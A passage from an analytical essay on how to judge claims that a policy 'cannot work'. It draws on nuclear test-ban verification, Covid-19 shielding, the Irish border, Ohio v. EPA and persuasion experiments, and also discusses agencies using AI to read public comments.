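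### Verifying a ban on nuclear tests

Critics of a ban on all nuclear tests also objected on technical grounds that a country could explode a bomb underground and pass the tremor off as an earthquake. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and recommended a worldwide monitoring system, but they had data from only one underground explosion.

More data made the problem look worse. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* says that officials considered the results of Hardtack II, an American test series that October, much more reliable. A declassified report in an online archive run by the advocacy group ICAAD adds that the Geneva conclusions about underground tests "had to be substantially revised". Someone who followed the evidence in 1959 should have become more doubtful about the ban.

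The American government responded by proposing a narrower ban, which would cover only underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. A briefing answer in the same ICAAD archive defends this proposal against a "quite pessimistic" summary from Congress. The two sides also argued about how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year, and the United States lowered its demand from between 10 and 20 to seven, according to Science for Peace (1984), but they never agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Barth, a historian of science writing in *Physics Today*, attributes the treaty's limits to the disagreement over detection.

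Seismologists kept working on the problem. An explosion pushes outward evenly on the surrounding rock and produces mainly compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other, which produces mainly shear waves, so instruments can often tell explosions from earthquakes. By 1973 the chairman of the Senate's arms control subcommittee was citing "a host of national scientific experts" on recent progress, according to the Congressional Record. About a decade later, *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* argued that a network of seismic stations could soon detect a secret testing program.

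The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the organization set up to monitor it now runs stations around the world. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in February 2026 that the stations can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026).

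Floyd gave that figure after the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test on June 22, 2020. American officials said China had hidden it by "decoupling", which means muffling the blast, usually by setting it off in a large cavity. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, notes that no other government had confirmed the accusation. The network recorded two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but Floyd said they were far below the 500-tonne level. An American official put the magnitude at 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Each whole step down in magnitude means ten times less ground motion, so the argument in 2026 was about a tremor with roughly a hundredth the ground motion of the smallest that the United States had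 been willing to police around 1960.

About three months earlier, in October 2025, Floyd had made a stronger claim, that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Anyone who summarized only that statement would mark the verification objection as answered. When he gave the later figure, he conceded that the network could miss small explosions.

Solving most of the technical problem did not bring the treaty into force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, but some of the 44 had not, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear powers that refuse to ratify, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time*. The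 refusal also leaves part of the technical objection unresolved, because the treaty allows on-site inspections of suspicious events only once it is in force.

Even so, the campaign got much of what it wanted. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, says that every signatory is complying with the treaty. The American accusation against China challenges that claim. In late 2025, both the United States and Russia also threatened to resume testing. Work on detection continues, and on September 30, 2026, the American nuclear security agency set off conventional explosives underground to get better at spotting small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

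### Shielding the vulnerable from Covid-19

On October 5, 2020, the researchers Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya published the Great Barrington Declaration. They wanted "focused protection", in which people at low risk from Covid-19 would go back to normal life and build up immunity through infection while governments concentrated on protecting the old and the ill. Lenzer reported in *Covid-19*, a *BMJ* news story, that almost 6,300 doctors and public health scientists had signed within two days.

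Critics asked how anyone could keep the virus away from vulnerable people while it spread through everyone around them. The Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, quoted one who sympathized with the declaration's motives but pointed out that doctors had no vaccine and no widely usable antiviral drug. Without these, the scientist could not see how focused protection would work "in any practical, reliable or safe way".

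The declaration mostly deferred the question. It gave a few examples, such as frequent testing of nursing-home visitors and grocery deliveries for retired people, and left the full list to public health professionals. AIER, the free-market institute that had hosted the three researchers, defended this. It accused critics of wanting something like a 500-page policy paper and expected local agencies and volunteers to help where needed. A short declaration has little room for detail, so its brevity alone was weak evidence that no plan existed. But volunteers would still have needed to know how to help, for example, a bus driver who lived with his 80-year-old mother.

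The three researchers later addressed that case on the declaration's website. They suggested that an older person in a shared household could stay for a while with a friend or sibling of similar age, or in an empty hotel room as a last resort. Older employees who couldn't work from home could take leave, and nursing homes could rely on staff who had already recovered from the virus. After that, it was wrong to say that the researchers had never explained how shielding would work.

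Critics had already disputed whether such measures could cover enough people. In mid-October a group of scientists published the John Snow Memorandum, an open letter in *The Lancet*, which said that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions. It called isolating so many people for so long practically impossible. *We should focus on protecting the vulnerable from Covid infection*, an opinion article in support of the declaration, cited more than 600,000 co-signers and the damage that lockdowns had done in poor countries. These may be reasons to want a different policy, but they don't make shielding easier.

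No country carried out the whole plan, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. Britain gave its first vaccinations outside trials nine weeks after the declaration appeared, after which governments could protect vulnerable people much more directly. A witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes the belief in very effective shielding as a minority view among academics, which is evidence of expert opinion but not a test of the idea.

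### The Irish border

Before the United Kingdom voted on leaving the European Union in June 2016, several politicians warned about the land border between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, which would stay in the EU. George Osborne, the finance minister, said that if the UK left the EU's customs union, somebody would have to check goods crossing the border. The Cyprus Mail's *So this is “Getting Brexit Done” is it?* (2021) describes how the former prime ministers John Major and Tony Blair visited Londonderry together to make a similar point. Theresa May, then home secretary, also expected difficulties, according to PoliticsHome's *Theresa May said leaving the European Union WOULD mean a hard border*.

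Leave campaigners did reply, but they contradicted one another. Boris Johnson said arrangements at the border would be "absolutely unchanged", according to the BBC's *Boris Johnson*. Theresa Villiers, the Northern Ireland secretary, expected the border to remain as free-flowing as before and dismissed the warnings as "scare tactics". Lord Lawson, chairman of Vote Leave, said in April there "would have to be border controls", though he didn't think they would keep Irish people out. Full Fact's *The Irish border and Brexit* (2016) includes both his statement and Villiers's. A Cabinet Office report from Villiers's own government also contradicted her, according to The Irish News' *Theresa Villiers bluntly told she's wrong over post-Brexit border* (2016).

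Johnson and Villiers both relied on the Common Travel Area, which has let people move freely between the two countries since the 1920s. In a Vote Leave statement preserved by News Sniffer, a site that archives news stories, Villiers said it would continue, and it has. But it covers people, and Osborne was talking about goods. Customs posts stood along the same border from 1923 until 1993, for most of the travel area's history. Schickler (2016), in *Boris assurances on Northern Ireland unconvincing*, pointed out that the precedent was also flawed because the border had never divided an EU member from a non-member, since both countries joined on the same day in 1973. A patient non-expert could have checked all of this before voting.

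After the referendum, May became prime minister and promised to leave the customs union, keep the land border "frictionless" and avoid a customs border between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK. These promises conflicted. If the UK set its own tariffs and product standards, officials would have to check goods either on the island of Ireland or between Northern Ireland and Great Britain, and May had ruled out both.

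May's agreement with the EU included a "backstop", which would have kept the whole UK in a customs arrangement with the EU until somebody found another solution. In January 2019 the House of Commons voted to replace it with "alternative arrangements" but did not specify any. Supporters had in mind electronic declarations, schemes for trusted traders and inspections away from the border. A year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *‘This folly’*, Johnson had argued that managing the border would be no harder than running London's congestion charge. Cameras enforce that charge by reading number plates, but they can't show whether the beef in a truck meets European standards.

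When Johnson ran to succeed May, he promised party members in Belfast that he would never allow "any kind of division down the Irish Sea", according to The London Economic. In October 2019, as prime minister, he agreed to such a division, under which Northern Ireland would follow EU rules on goods and officials would check shipments arriving from Great Britain. A further deal in 2023, the Windsor Framework, removed many of those checks.

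The land border stayed open, so people who predicted customs posts there were wrong, and Johnson's 2016 claim was nearly true. Osborne's underlying objection still held, because leaving the customs union did require new checks, which the government applied to goods crossing the Irish Sea instead.

### "It cannot work" as a standard argument

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to be wary of feasibility objections. He examined two centuries of arguments against reform and found that opponents kept making the same few kinds of argument. One was the "futility thesis", the claim that a reform will change nothing because deeper forces decide the outcome. For example, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto held that giving everyone the vote would make little difference, since a small elite would rule anyway.

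The Commerce Department used the futility thesis against CFC controls in 1987, saying that American action in the 1970s had not reduced emissions and that acting alone again "would be no more successful". DuPont, which had no reason to exaggerate what the restrictions had achieved, had written in 1986 that world production fell after they were introduced and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. The department was therefore wrong that they had no effect, though it was right that the effect didn't last, since production later climbed back to its old level.

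If opponents say "it cannot work" about nearly every reform, their saying it again is weak evidence that a policy is unworkable. Suppose critics would raise the objection 95% of the time against an unworkable policy and 80% of the time against a workable one. A reader who thought the policy 50% likely to be unworkable should then move only to 54%. Critics' reasons can be much stronger evidence, and so can admissions that hurt the speaker's own side. Lawson's remark about border controls gave voters better evidence than another warning from Osborne would have. DuPont's five-year estimate looks like a similar admission, but it deserves somewhat less weight if Maxwell and Briscoe are right that the company expected to profit from the substitutes.

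Hirschman did not think such arguments were always false, and those who called an unchanged border unworkable had a good case. He also found similar habits among reformers, including the claim that disaster is near unless people act at once. An advocate who answers a feasibility objection by calling it a familiar tactic has therefore not addressed whether the objection is correct.

### What a reader could have known

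| Objection | What a reader could have known at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate substitutes for CFCs | In 1986 the largest producer estimated five years, given incentives | Companies found substitutes after governments agreed to the cuts |
| Nobody can verify a ban on underground tests | In 1959, new data made detection look harder; by 1973, experts were reporting progress | Seismologists solved most of the problem, but the treaty isn't in force |
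| No way to shield the vulnerable | Proposals that nobody had tried on that scale; vaccines in final trials | Nobody tested it |
| Leaving the customs union means border checks | Leave campaigners' replies covered people, and Vote Leave's chairman expected controls | The government put the checks in the Irish Sea |

A funded line of research is a good sign, but its absence can mislead. By 1981 the large producers had stopped developing CFC substitutes. A more useful question for a reader then was whether they would start again if a law gave them a reason to. DuPont had spent $15 million on the search by the day governments agreed to the treaty. This didn't guarantee success, and a sensible reader in March 1988 would still have allowed for the chance that 134a was poisonous too.

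It also matters which policy the research supports. By October 2020, several Covid-19 vaccines were in large trials, with results due within months. They were a promising way to protect vulnerable people, but they also strengthened the case for delaying infections until vaccines arrived, the policy the declaration opposed.

The Irish border problem was different because May's promises ruled out every place to put checks, even if better technology could have made them quicker. A reader without any expertise can look for this kind of conflict by listing everything an advocate has promised and asking whether it could all be true at once. By 2019, the government had spent three years looking for alternative arrangements, with every reason to find them. Its failure to do so is much stronger evidence for the feasibility objection than a campaigner's silence during a referendum.

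A detailed plan is most useful when it can still work if some of the details turn out to be wrong. The Montreal Protocol began with a freeze on CFCs, followed by a 20% cut and then another 30%, and it let governments change the schedule as evidence came in. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Focused protection left less room for correction, because if shielding had failed after governments lifted restrictions, many people would have died before officials could change course.

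### Why four cases give no base rate

Four chosen cases cannot show how often feasibility objections turn out to be right. These are famous and well documented, and they illustrate different points. Advocates of drastic policies like to cite the CFC treaty, and AI campaigners like to cite arms control, while skeptics prefer to cite Brexit. Even if advocates had overcome two of four randomly drawn objections, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate at which they overcome them would run from about 7% to 93%.

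To estimate a base rate, researchers would need a list of policies chosen without regard to their outcomes. They could draw a random sample from all the proposed bans and phase-outs that received a hearing in the US Congress between 1970 and 2005, including those that failed. Readers who did not know what happened next would record each feasibility objection in the transcripts, whether it was answered, and whether anyone was funding work on the problem. Other researchers would then judge whether each obstacle was still there 15 years later.

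If advocates had overcome half of 100 objections, the interval would narrow to 40–60%. Researchers could also test whether funded research is as good a sign as it seems. If advocates overcame 60% of objections where research was under way and 30% where it wasn't, a study would need about 42 objections of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many of them concerned the same bill, because those objections would tend to have the same outcome.

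Many of the sampled policies would never have become law, so nobody would know whether the objections to them were sound. Researchers should report those cases separately instead of dropping them. Legislators are more likely to reject a policy when the objections to it are strong, so a study of adopted policies alone would make feasibility objections look weaker than they are.

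## When the law requires an answer

Campaigners can ignore a feasibility objection, but a US federal agency writing a regulation usually can't. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, considers them, and issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons. If the agency leaves a significant comment unanswered, people harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can set the rule aside.

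The Act only requires agencies to consider comments. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that courts added the duty to reply. From the 1970s, judges treated an unanswered objection as a sign that a rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described replying as a required step in making a rule. A written reply lets judges check that officials considered the comment.

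Levin thinks the duty to reply mostly works well, partly because critics find a rule's weak points for the agency. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2011 would have made agencies discuss a fixed list of considerations in every rule, including some that nobody cared about. But replying takes time, and well-funded groups can slow a rule by sending the agency huge numbers of comments.

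### What makes a comment significant

Courts, including the D.C. Circuit (2007), commonly ask whether a comment is relevant and whether the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. Suppose an agency proposes to require a filter on every factory chimney. The agency doesn't have to answer a letter that just calls it a disgrace, but it does have to answer an engineer who explains that nobody makes the filter for chimneys wider than two meters, because the rule couldn't stand as written if the engineer is right.

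Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or hidden in a long document, but judges don't always agree on which comments those are. Levin describes two appeals courts that considered the same comment, a conservation group's warning that one provision of a tax rule might discourage landowners from permanently giving up the right to develop their land. One court held in 2021 that the Treasury's reply was too cursory, and the other held in 2022 that the warning was too general to need a reply. Levin finds it hard to say which was right. He would ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to consider the comment.

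The number of people who raise an objection makes no legal difference. Andrew Emery, who runs a regulatory consulting firm, stresses that agencies have to answer significant issues, not each comment separately. Ten thousand copies of a form letter may therefore need one answer, the same as a single letter from an engineer. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) mentions two recent proposals that each drew more than 100,000 comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to answer comments for the government, warn that such totals can hide the few comments that would help officials improve a rule.

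### Ohio v. EPA

The best-known recent dispute over an unanswered feasibility objection is the Supreme Court case *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), which concerned a plan for reducing smog.

Wind carries ozone and the pollutants that form it across state lines. The Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its pollution from contributing significantly to its neighbors' failure to meet federal air standards. If a state's plan for doing so is inadequate, EPA must impose one of its own. In 2022 EPA proposed to reject the plans of more than 20 states and replace them with a single federal plan. The final version, published in June 2023, covered 23 states.

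EPA decided how much each power plant and factory should do by looking for the "knee in the curve", the cost per ton beyond which more spending would cut little more pollution. It then required measures up to that cost in every covered state. Critics asked what would happen if some states dropped out.

An invented example with two states shows why that might matter. In the first state, old power plants can keep making large cuts until the cost reaches $8,000 a ton. In the second, modern plants have little left to cut beyond $2,000 a ton. A curve for both states might bend at $8,000. If the first state leaves and EPA redraws the curve for the second alone, it bends at $2,000, so the original plan would make the remaining plants spend too much. But if EPA draws the curve from national data, it bends at the same place no matter which states leave.

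Twelve states did drop out, because courts suspended EPA's rejection of their plans and EPA could not apply the federal plan there. They accounted for over 70% of the emissions EPA had meant to address. Ohio, other states and several industry groups asked the Supreme Court to suspend the plan for them too, and in June 2024 it did so by five votes to four.

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. EPA had added a "severability" clause, which said the plan would continue in the remaining states if any left, citing public health and companies' need to plan. Gorsuch accepted that the clause showed EPA knew about the concern, but wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation." EPA hadn't explained why the same measures would still be cost-effective with fewer states, and its lawyer could not say for certain that the analysis would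 give the same result for a single state.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that anyone had clearly raised this objection. The closest comment she could find was one sentence from an industry coalition, which another group had repeated almost word for word. The coalition wrote that if EPA ended up treating the states' own plans differently, it would have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution". In that passage, the coalition was complaining that EPA had proposed a federal plan before it finished rejecting the states' plans. EPA answered that complaint by saying it had to start early to meet a legal deadline.

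Barrett also thought the final rule contained most of an answer to the majority's question. Some commenters had wanted EPA to use data only from the covered states, and EPA had explained why it preferred national data. Limits based on national data would not depend on which states took part.

### Where the two opinions disagree

The justices disagreed about four things that a reader can check in any debate:

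| Test | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Was the objection specific? | Specific enough, since critics don't have to use identical words in court | No, the comments were about the order of EPA's decisions |
| Was it material? | It concerned an important part of the problem | Probably not, because the limits appeared to rest on national data |
| Did the agency have notice? | Yes, as the severability clause showed | EPA knew states might leave, but not that critics thought this would change the limits |
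| Did the reply meet the point? | No, EPA sidestepped it | Probably, because a reader could work out EPA's reasoning from the rule |

Barrett has the better argument about specificity, because the coalition's sentence does not mention costs and the majority had to supply the link between "new modeling" and the knee in the curve. Gorsuch has the better argument about the severability clause, because a plan can be good for public health and still set its limits in the wrong place. Whether EPA answered the objection depends on how much work a reader should have to do to find the answer. MIRI's reply about splitting a training run among small sites is in a definition, and EPA's was in a defense of its data, so someone who searches only for a direct reply will miss both.

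How much a reader can infer from an agency's silence depends most on whether the agency noticed the objection. Suppose the reader starts with a 50% chance that the agency has a good answer. Suppose also that an agency that has noticed an objection stays silent only 5% of the time when it has a good answer, since it could lose in court, but 60% of the time when it doesn't. Its silence then lowers the chance that it has a good answer to 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. If there is only an even chance that officials noticed the objection, silence lowers the chance only to about 40%, because they never answer objections they haven't noticed.

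The tests also apply to people who have no legal duty to reply. The objection that a halt could never be enforced is too vague to require much of an answer. The objection that eight small clusters of chips could together reach MIRI's training limit is specific, and it is material because MIRI would have to change its draft if inspectors couldn't find the clusters.

### What happened to the plan

The Supreme Court did not find the plan unworkable with fewer states. Gorsuch allowed that there might be a good explanation, but "it does not appear in the final rule." The states' lawyer conceded at the hearing that redoing the analysis could leave the cost limit unchanged or even raise it.

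EPA had published an explanation in spring 2024, a few months before the ruling. The majority refused to consult it because the Clean Air Act limits judges to the material EPA had on file when it issued the rule. That September, an appeals court let EPA reply more fully. EPA's *Federal "Good Neighbor Plan"* (2024) said that each state's obligations would be the same in any combination of states. *EPA seeks to buttress smog control plan defense* (Reilly, 2024) quotes the agency as writing that "it would not matter if there were one state or 50 states".

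EPA had now answered the objection that the majority considered unanswered, although nothing about the pollution or the power plants had changed. A pipeline company challenged EPA's answer in February 2025. According to *Air Transport Rules*, a timeline from Harvard's environmental law program (EELP), the Trump administration announced in March that it would roll back the plan. The appeals court paused the litigation in April without deciding whether EPA's reasoning was correct.

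The Supreme Court's ruling against EPA supports the conclusion that the agency probably hadn't explained itself well enough in June 2023, not that smog plans fail when states leave them. The ruling still had large practical effects. Barrett warned that it would leave many upwind states free to keep polluting their neighbors for several years. Levin notes that critics see the case as judges using a fairly minor gap in an explanation to block a needed rule, though he would not abolish the duty to reply.

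### Dropped arguments in debating contests

Competitive policy debating has a much stricter rule. Two teams, usually of American high school or college students, argue for and against a plan, and many judges treat any argument that a team "drops", or fails to answer, as conceded. If the team against the plan claims that inspectors could not enforce it and the other team never replies, the judge will normally assume that they couldn't, as long as the claim came with a reason.

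This rule suits a debate contest because both teams hear every argument and have equal speaking time, and the judge has to name a winner. It also discourages judges from deciding the round on their own opinions, since they aren't supposed to supply an answer that the debaters missed.

Treating unanswered objections as conceded is a poor way to find out what is true. In the usual high school debate format, the team defending the plan must answer 13 minutes of opposing speeches in a five-minute rebuttal. An objection that takes ten seconds to state can take a minute to refute, so a team can gain by making more objections than its opponents have time to answer. An inquiry can continue after the last speech, and a good answer counts even if it comes from the audience.

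By a convention called "fiat", debaters also assume that the government adopts the plan, so a team gets little credit for arguing that Congress would never pass it. The team can still argue that the plan wouldn't work once adopted. Someone who learned to argue this way could be very good at answering questions about the treaty's inspections but have little practice with the objection that no president would sign it.

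The duty to answer comments is milder than the debaters' rule, because an agency can safely ignore weak objections. But courts also have a dropped-argument rule, and the majority applied it in *Ohio v. EPA*. Barrett had argued that any gap in EPA's explanation was harmless, since a fuller reply would probably not have changed the plan. Gorsuch declined to consider this because the government's lawyers hadn't argued it. Barrett replied that the challengers' theory had kept changing during the case, and that EPA had less than two weeks to answer several applications.

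### When software reads the comments

Agencies increasingly use AI to read comments, and federal agencies had already used it for years to categorize them, according to ProPublica. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that EPA had said it might use AI to help read and respond to comments on certain rules. An EPA regional office is piloting generative AI to summarize comments and draft replies, according to the National Law Review. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses a generative tool to analyze comments.

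In 2025 DOGE, the government's cost-cutting office, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations and claimed that automating the research, writing and analysis of comments would save 93% of the working hours, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

No official can read 100,000 letters closely, but software can group the duplicates so that people have time for the rest. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests that AI summaries could also improve public confidence by showing that agencies care more about the substance of comments than about their number.

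The software may miss a significant objection. Suppose it catches each one 95% of the time, and a proposal receives 20. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If a person then checks the comments and finds 80% of what the software missed, the chance falls to 18%.

A summary can also include a comment but leave out the part that matters. In its published response to the industry coalition in 2023, EPA described the coalition as complaining that the agency had prejudged the states' plans. This fairly described the passage but left out the remark about new modeling that the outcome of the Supreme Court case later depended on. An AI system that summarized the passage by its main point would probably leave out the remark too.

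The agency still has a legal duty to answer a significant objection that its software misses. The comment remains in the public file, and whoever sent it can go to court and argue that the agency had notice. If the judges agree, they can suspend the rule or send it back, possibly years after the agency thought it had finished. If nobody sues, the rule takes effect without an answer, and officials may never learn that they missed the objection. Readers may then assume the agency had no good answer, even though nobody there had seen the objection.

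Using AI to draft replies creates a different risk, because a language model can write a fluent paragraph that acknowledges an objection without answering it. In the majority's view, EPA's severability clause failed in the same way. An official who checks only that each objection has a reply would approve both.

Outsiders can look for these mistakes more easily if they know that an agency used AI. Governing for Impact wrote in the Yale Journal on Regulation that it had asked the federal personnel office to disclose whether the office had used AI on a proposed rule about government employees and, if so, which product it had used and how it had made that choice. Knowing the product would help experts judge how often it fails. To find a particular missed objection, they would also need to compare the agency's summaries with the original comments.

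## Experiments on how audiences notice missing answers

Experiments show that people watching a debate often fail to notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one the moderator asked. Unlike agency officials, viewers have no duty to check that each significant objection has a reply.

### Answering a similar question

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, reported four studies of whether listeners notice a dodged question, with 1,139 listeners in total. Each used a mock political debate. After the first speaker answered a question about education, the moderator questioned a second speaker, who always gave the same answer about universal health care. Some listeners heard the moderator ask him about health care, which he answered, and others heard a question about illegal drug use, which he dodged. At the end, listeners picked the moderator's question to him from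 four options: education, health care, the drug problem or the War on Terror. The table shows how many picked correctly.

| Study | Listeners | Speaker answered the question | Speaker answered a similar question | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 85% | 45% | 69% when listeners knew to watch for a dodge |
| 2 | 243 | 82% | 54% | 70% when the question was about the War on Terror |
| 3 | 275 | 84% | 67% | 84% when he answered the right question haltingly |
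| 4 | 288 | 85% | 39% | 88% when the dodged question stayed on screen |

In the first study, 40% of the people who heard the dodge thought the moderator had asked about health care. The speaker's answer was unambiguous. When Rogers and Norton gave it in writing to 48 other people, 94% matched it to the health care question.

Listeners did better when they had a reason to pay attention to the question. In the first study, some knew in advance that they would have to say how much they liked the speakers. Only 25% of them remembered the drug question, the rate expected from random guessing. Among people without special instructions, 39% remembered it, but the difference could be due to chance. Rogers and Norton concluded that people normally watch a debate to judge the speakers. Listeners who had voted in 2008 were no better at noticing the dodge than those who hadn't.

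The dodge also did little to lower listeners' ratings of the speaker. Listeners in the second study rated his honesty, ability, likability and trustworthiness on a six-point scale. He averaged 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he dodged the one about drugs, not a significant difference. His rating fell to 2.75 when he responded to a question about the War on Terror by talking about health care. In the third study, listeners rated him lower when he answered the question asked with pauses and "um"s (2.78) than when he fluently answered a different one (3.24).

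Remembering the question is an imperfect measure of noticing a dodge. In the second study, listeners who remembered the War on Terror question rated the speaker much lower than those who had forgotten it, but remembering the drug question made little difference to the ratings. Some who remembered the drug question may have thought health care was a reasonable response.

The size of the effect also varied between studies. The third study used the same video of the drug question as the first, but 67% of listeners remembered the question, compared with 39% of the uninstructed listeners in the first study. A single figure for how often dodges succeed would therefore be unreliable.

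Keeping the question on screen made a large difference, though Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" could help a dodger. When discussing whether a pause needs an international agreement, Representative Casar made a remark about voluntary commitments that would look like an answer under the caption "AI regulation" but not under "What if China carries on?"

### Why silence should mean the worst

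A fluent answer to the wrong question may distract listeners from the missing answer by giving them something else to judge. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied what people infer from an obvious silence.

In one experimental game, a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher guess.

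Economic theory predicts that receivers will treat silence as the worst news. Suppose they took it to mean 3, the average. Senders with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by reporting it, so only those with a 1, 2 or 3 would have reason to stay silent. Receivers who realized this would guess 2. But then senders with a 3 should report, which leaves 1 and 2, so receivers should guess 1.5. Senders with a 2 should then report as well. Only senders with a 1 would still be silent, so receivers should guess 1.

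In an experiment reported in a 2018 draft by Jin and colleagues, 324 people, most of them undergraduates, each played 45 rounds. Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only about 45% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. When a sender was silent, receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average.

Some silent senders had a 2 or a 3, so guessing 1 every time would have been too low. Even allowing for that, receivers guessed too high. Another 84 people played a version with numbers from 1 to 10, in which the average withheld number was 2.6 and the average guess was 3.4. Raising the payoffs tenfold did not noticeably improve receivers' guesses.

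Senders understood this weakness well. In the group where players kept the same role throughout, senders estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a silence, close to the true average of 2.24. A sender with a 2 could therefore expect to gain a little by hiding it. Even people who played both roles were shrewder as senders than as receivers.

Players guessed much more accurately when they got feedback. In one group, players learned the true number after every round. Their average guess when the sender stayed silent was 1.9, and by the last 15 rounds they hardly overestimated. Receivers who got no feedback and never played as senders showed no significant improvement.

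People who follow policy debates are mostly like the group without feedback. Someone who gives an advocate the benefit of the doubt about hidden data centers may not learn for decades, if ever, whether a good answer existed.

However, an advocate's silence is usually weaker evidence than a sender's. Every sender in the game knows the number, can report it at no cost and can be sure that the receiver will see it. An advocate may be silent for innocent reasons that the game leaves out, such as a short article or a small staff. The results therefore suggest that many people are too charitable even when silence has no innocent explanation, but they don't show that readers should assume the worst about a campaign group.

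### What an advocate gains by raising an objection

Psychologists have studied how mentioning objections affects audiences by comparing "one-sided" messages, which ignore opposing arguments, with "two-sided" messages, which mention them. Some two-sided messages also refute the opposing arguments.

O’Keefe, a communication researcher, combined the results of these experiments in 1999. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarizes what he found:

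- In 42 studies, messages that mentioned and refuted objections were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored them (a correlation of 0.08).
- In 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored them (a correlation of −0.05).

These effects are small. If half of all listeners were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that refuting the objection persuaded 54% and ignoring it persuaded 46%. A correlation of −0.05 would mean that mentioning the objection without answering it persuaded 47.5% and ignoring it persuaded 52.5%. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) had found the same order in an experiment with 17 messages: refuting the objection was most persuasive, ignoring it came second, and mentioning it without an answer was least persuasive.

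An advocate can't rely on these averages in any particular case. O’Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed all 107 comparisons together. The average difference between two-sided and one-sided messages was almost exactly zero, which is unsurprising because they pooled messages that refuted objections with messages that didn't. But the results varied so widely that they calculated the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. The ranges for 28 of the 30 message choices they examined included both positive and negative values, so this uncertainty is normal in persuasion research.

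On average, then, advocates gain a little by raising an objection they can answer convincingly and do better to leave out one they can't. Rogers and Norton's results suggest that if a moderator asks directly about an objection they can't answer, they would do better to answer a similar question fluently. These incentives are part of why readers can infer something from an advocate's silence.

But advocates have only a weak incentive to give a good answer. It may win over a few more listeners, and it takes up space they could use for something else. Someone writing a one-page leaflet might reasonably leave out an excellent answer about inspections to make room for a paragraph about the danger. The process that pushes senders in the game to reveal their numbers would then stop early, leaving many good answers unpublished.

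O'Keefe found that, on topics other than advertising, mentioning an objection without refuting it made a message slightly less persuasive and no more credible. MIRI's researchers did something close to this when they wrote that their treaty might not survive the discovery of a method that needs few chips. The admission helps readers judge whether the treaty would work, but an advocate who cared only about winning support would probably have left it out.

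Closer reading may change these incentives. Many experiments have found that strong arguments have a bigger advantage over weak ones when people think carefully about a message. Advocates should therefore want attentive readers only if they have a good answer.

### Distant plans and detailed explanations

People may give feasibility less weight when a plan is far off. In *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions* (1998), the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to choose between assignments. Students cared more about how interesting the work was when it was weeks away, and more about how difficult it was when it was due soon.

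In 2009, Hakkyun Kim, Akshay Rao and Angela Lee found a similar pattern in political messages. Appeals about why to support a candidate worked better when the election was far off, and appeals about how the candidate would get things done worked better when it was soon.

If this applies to AI policy, a treaty that might take effect in ten years could attract supporters who would worry much more about inspections if it started next month. But the evidence has become less convincing. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the broader research on psychological distance and found strong signs that studies showing no effect had tended to stay unpublished. Correcting for this publication bias made the average effect much smaller. Their reanalysis covered the theory as a whole, so it doesn't settle how much distance changes the weight people give to feasibility.

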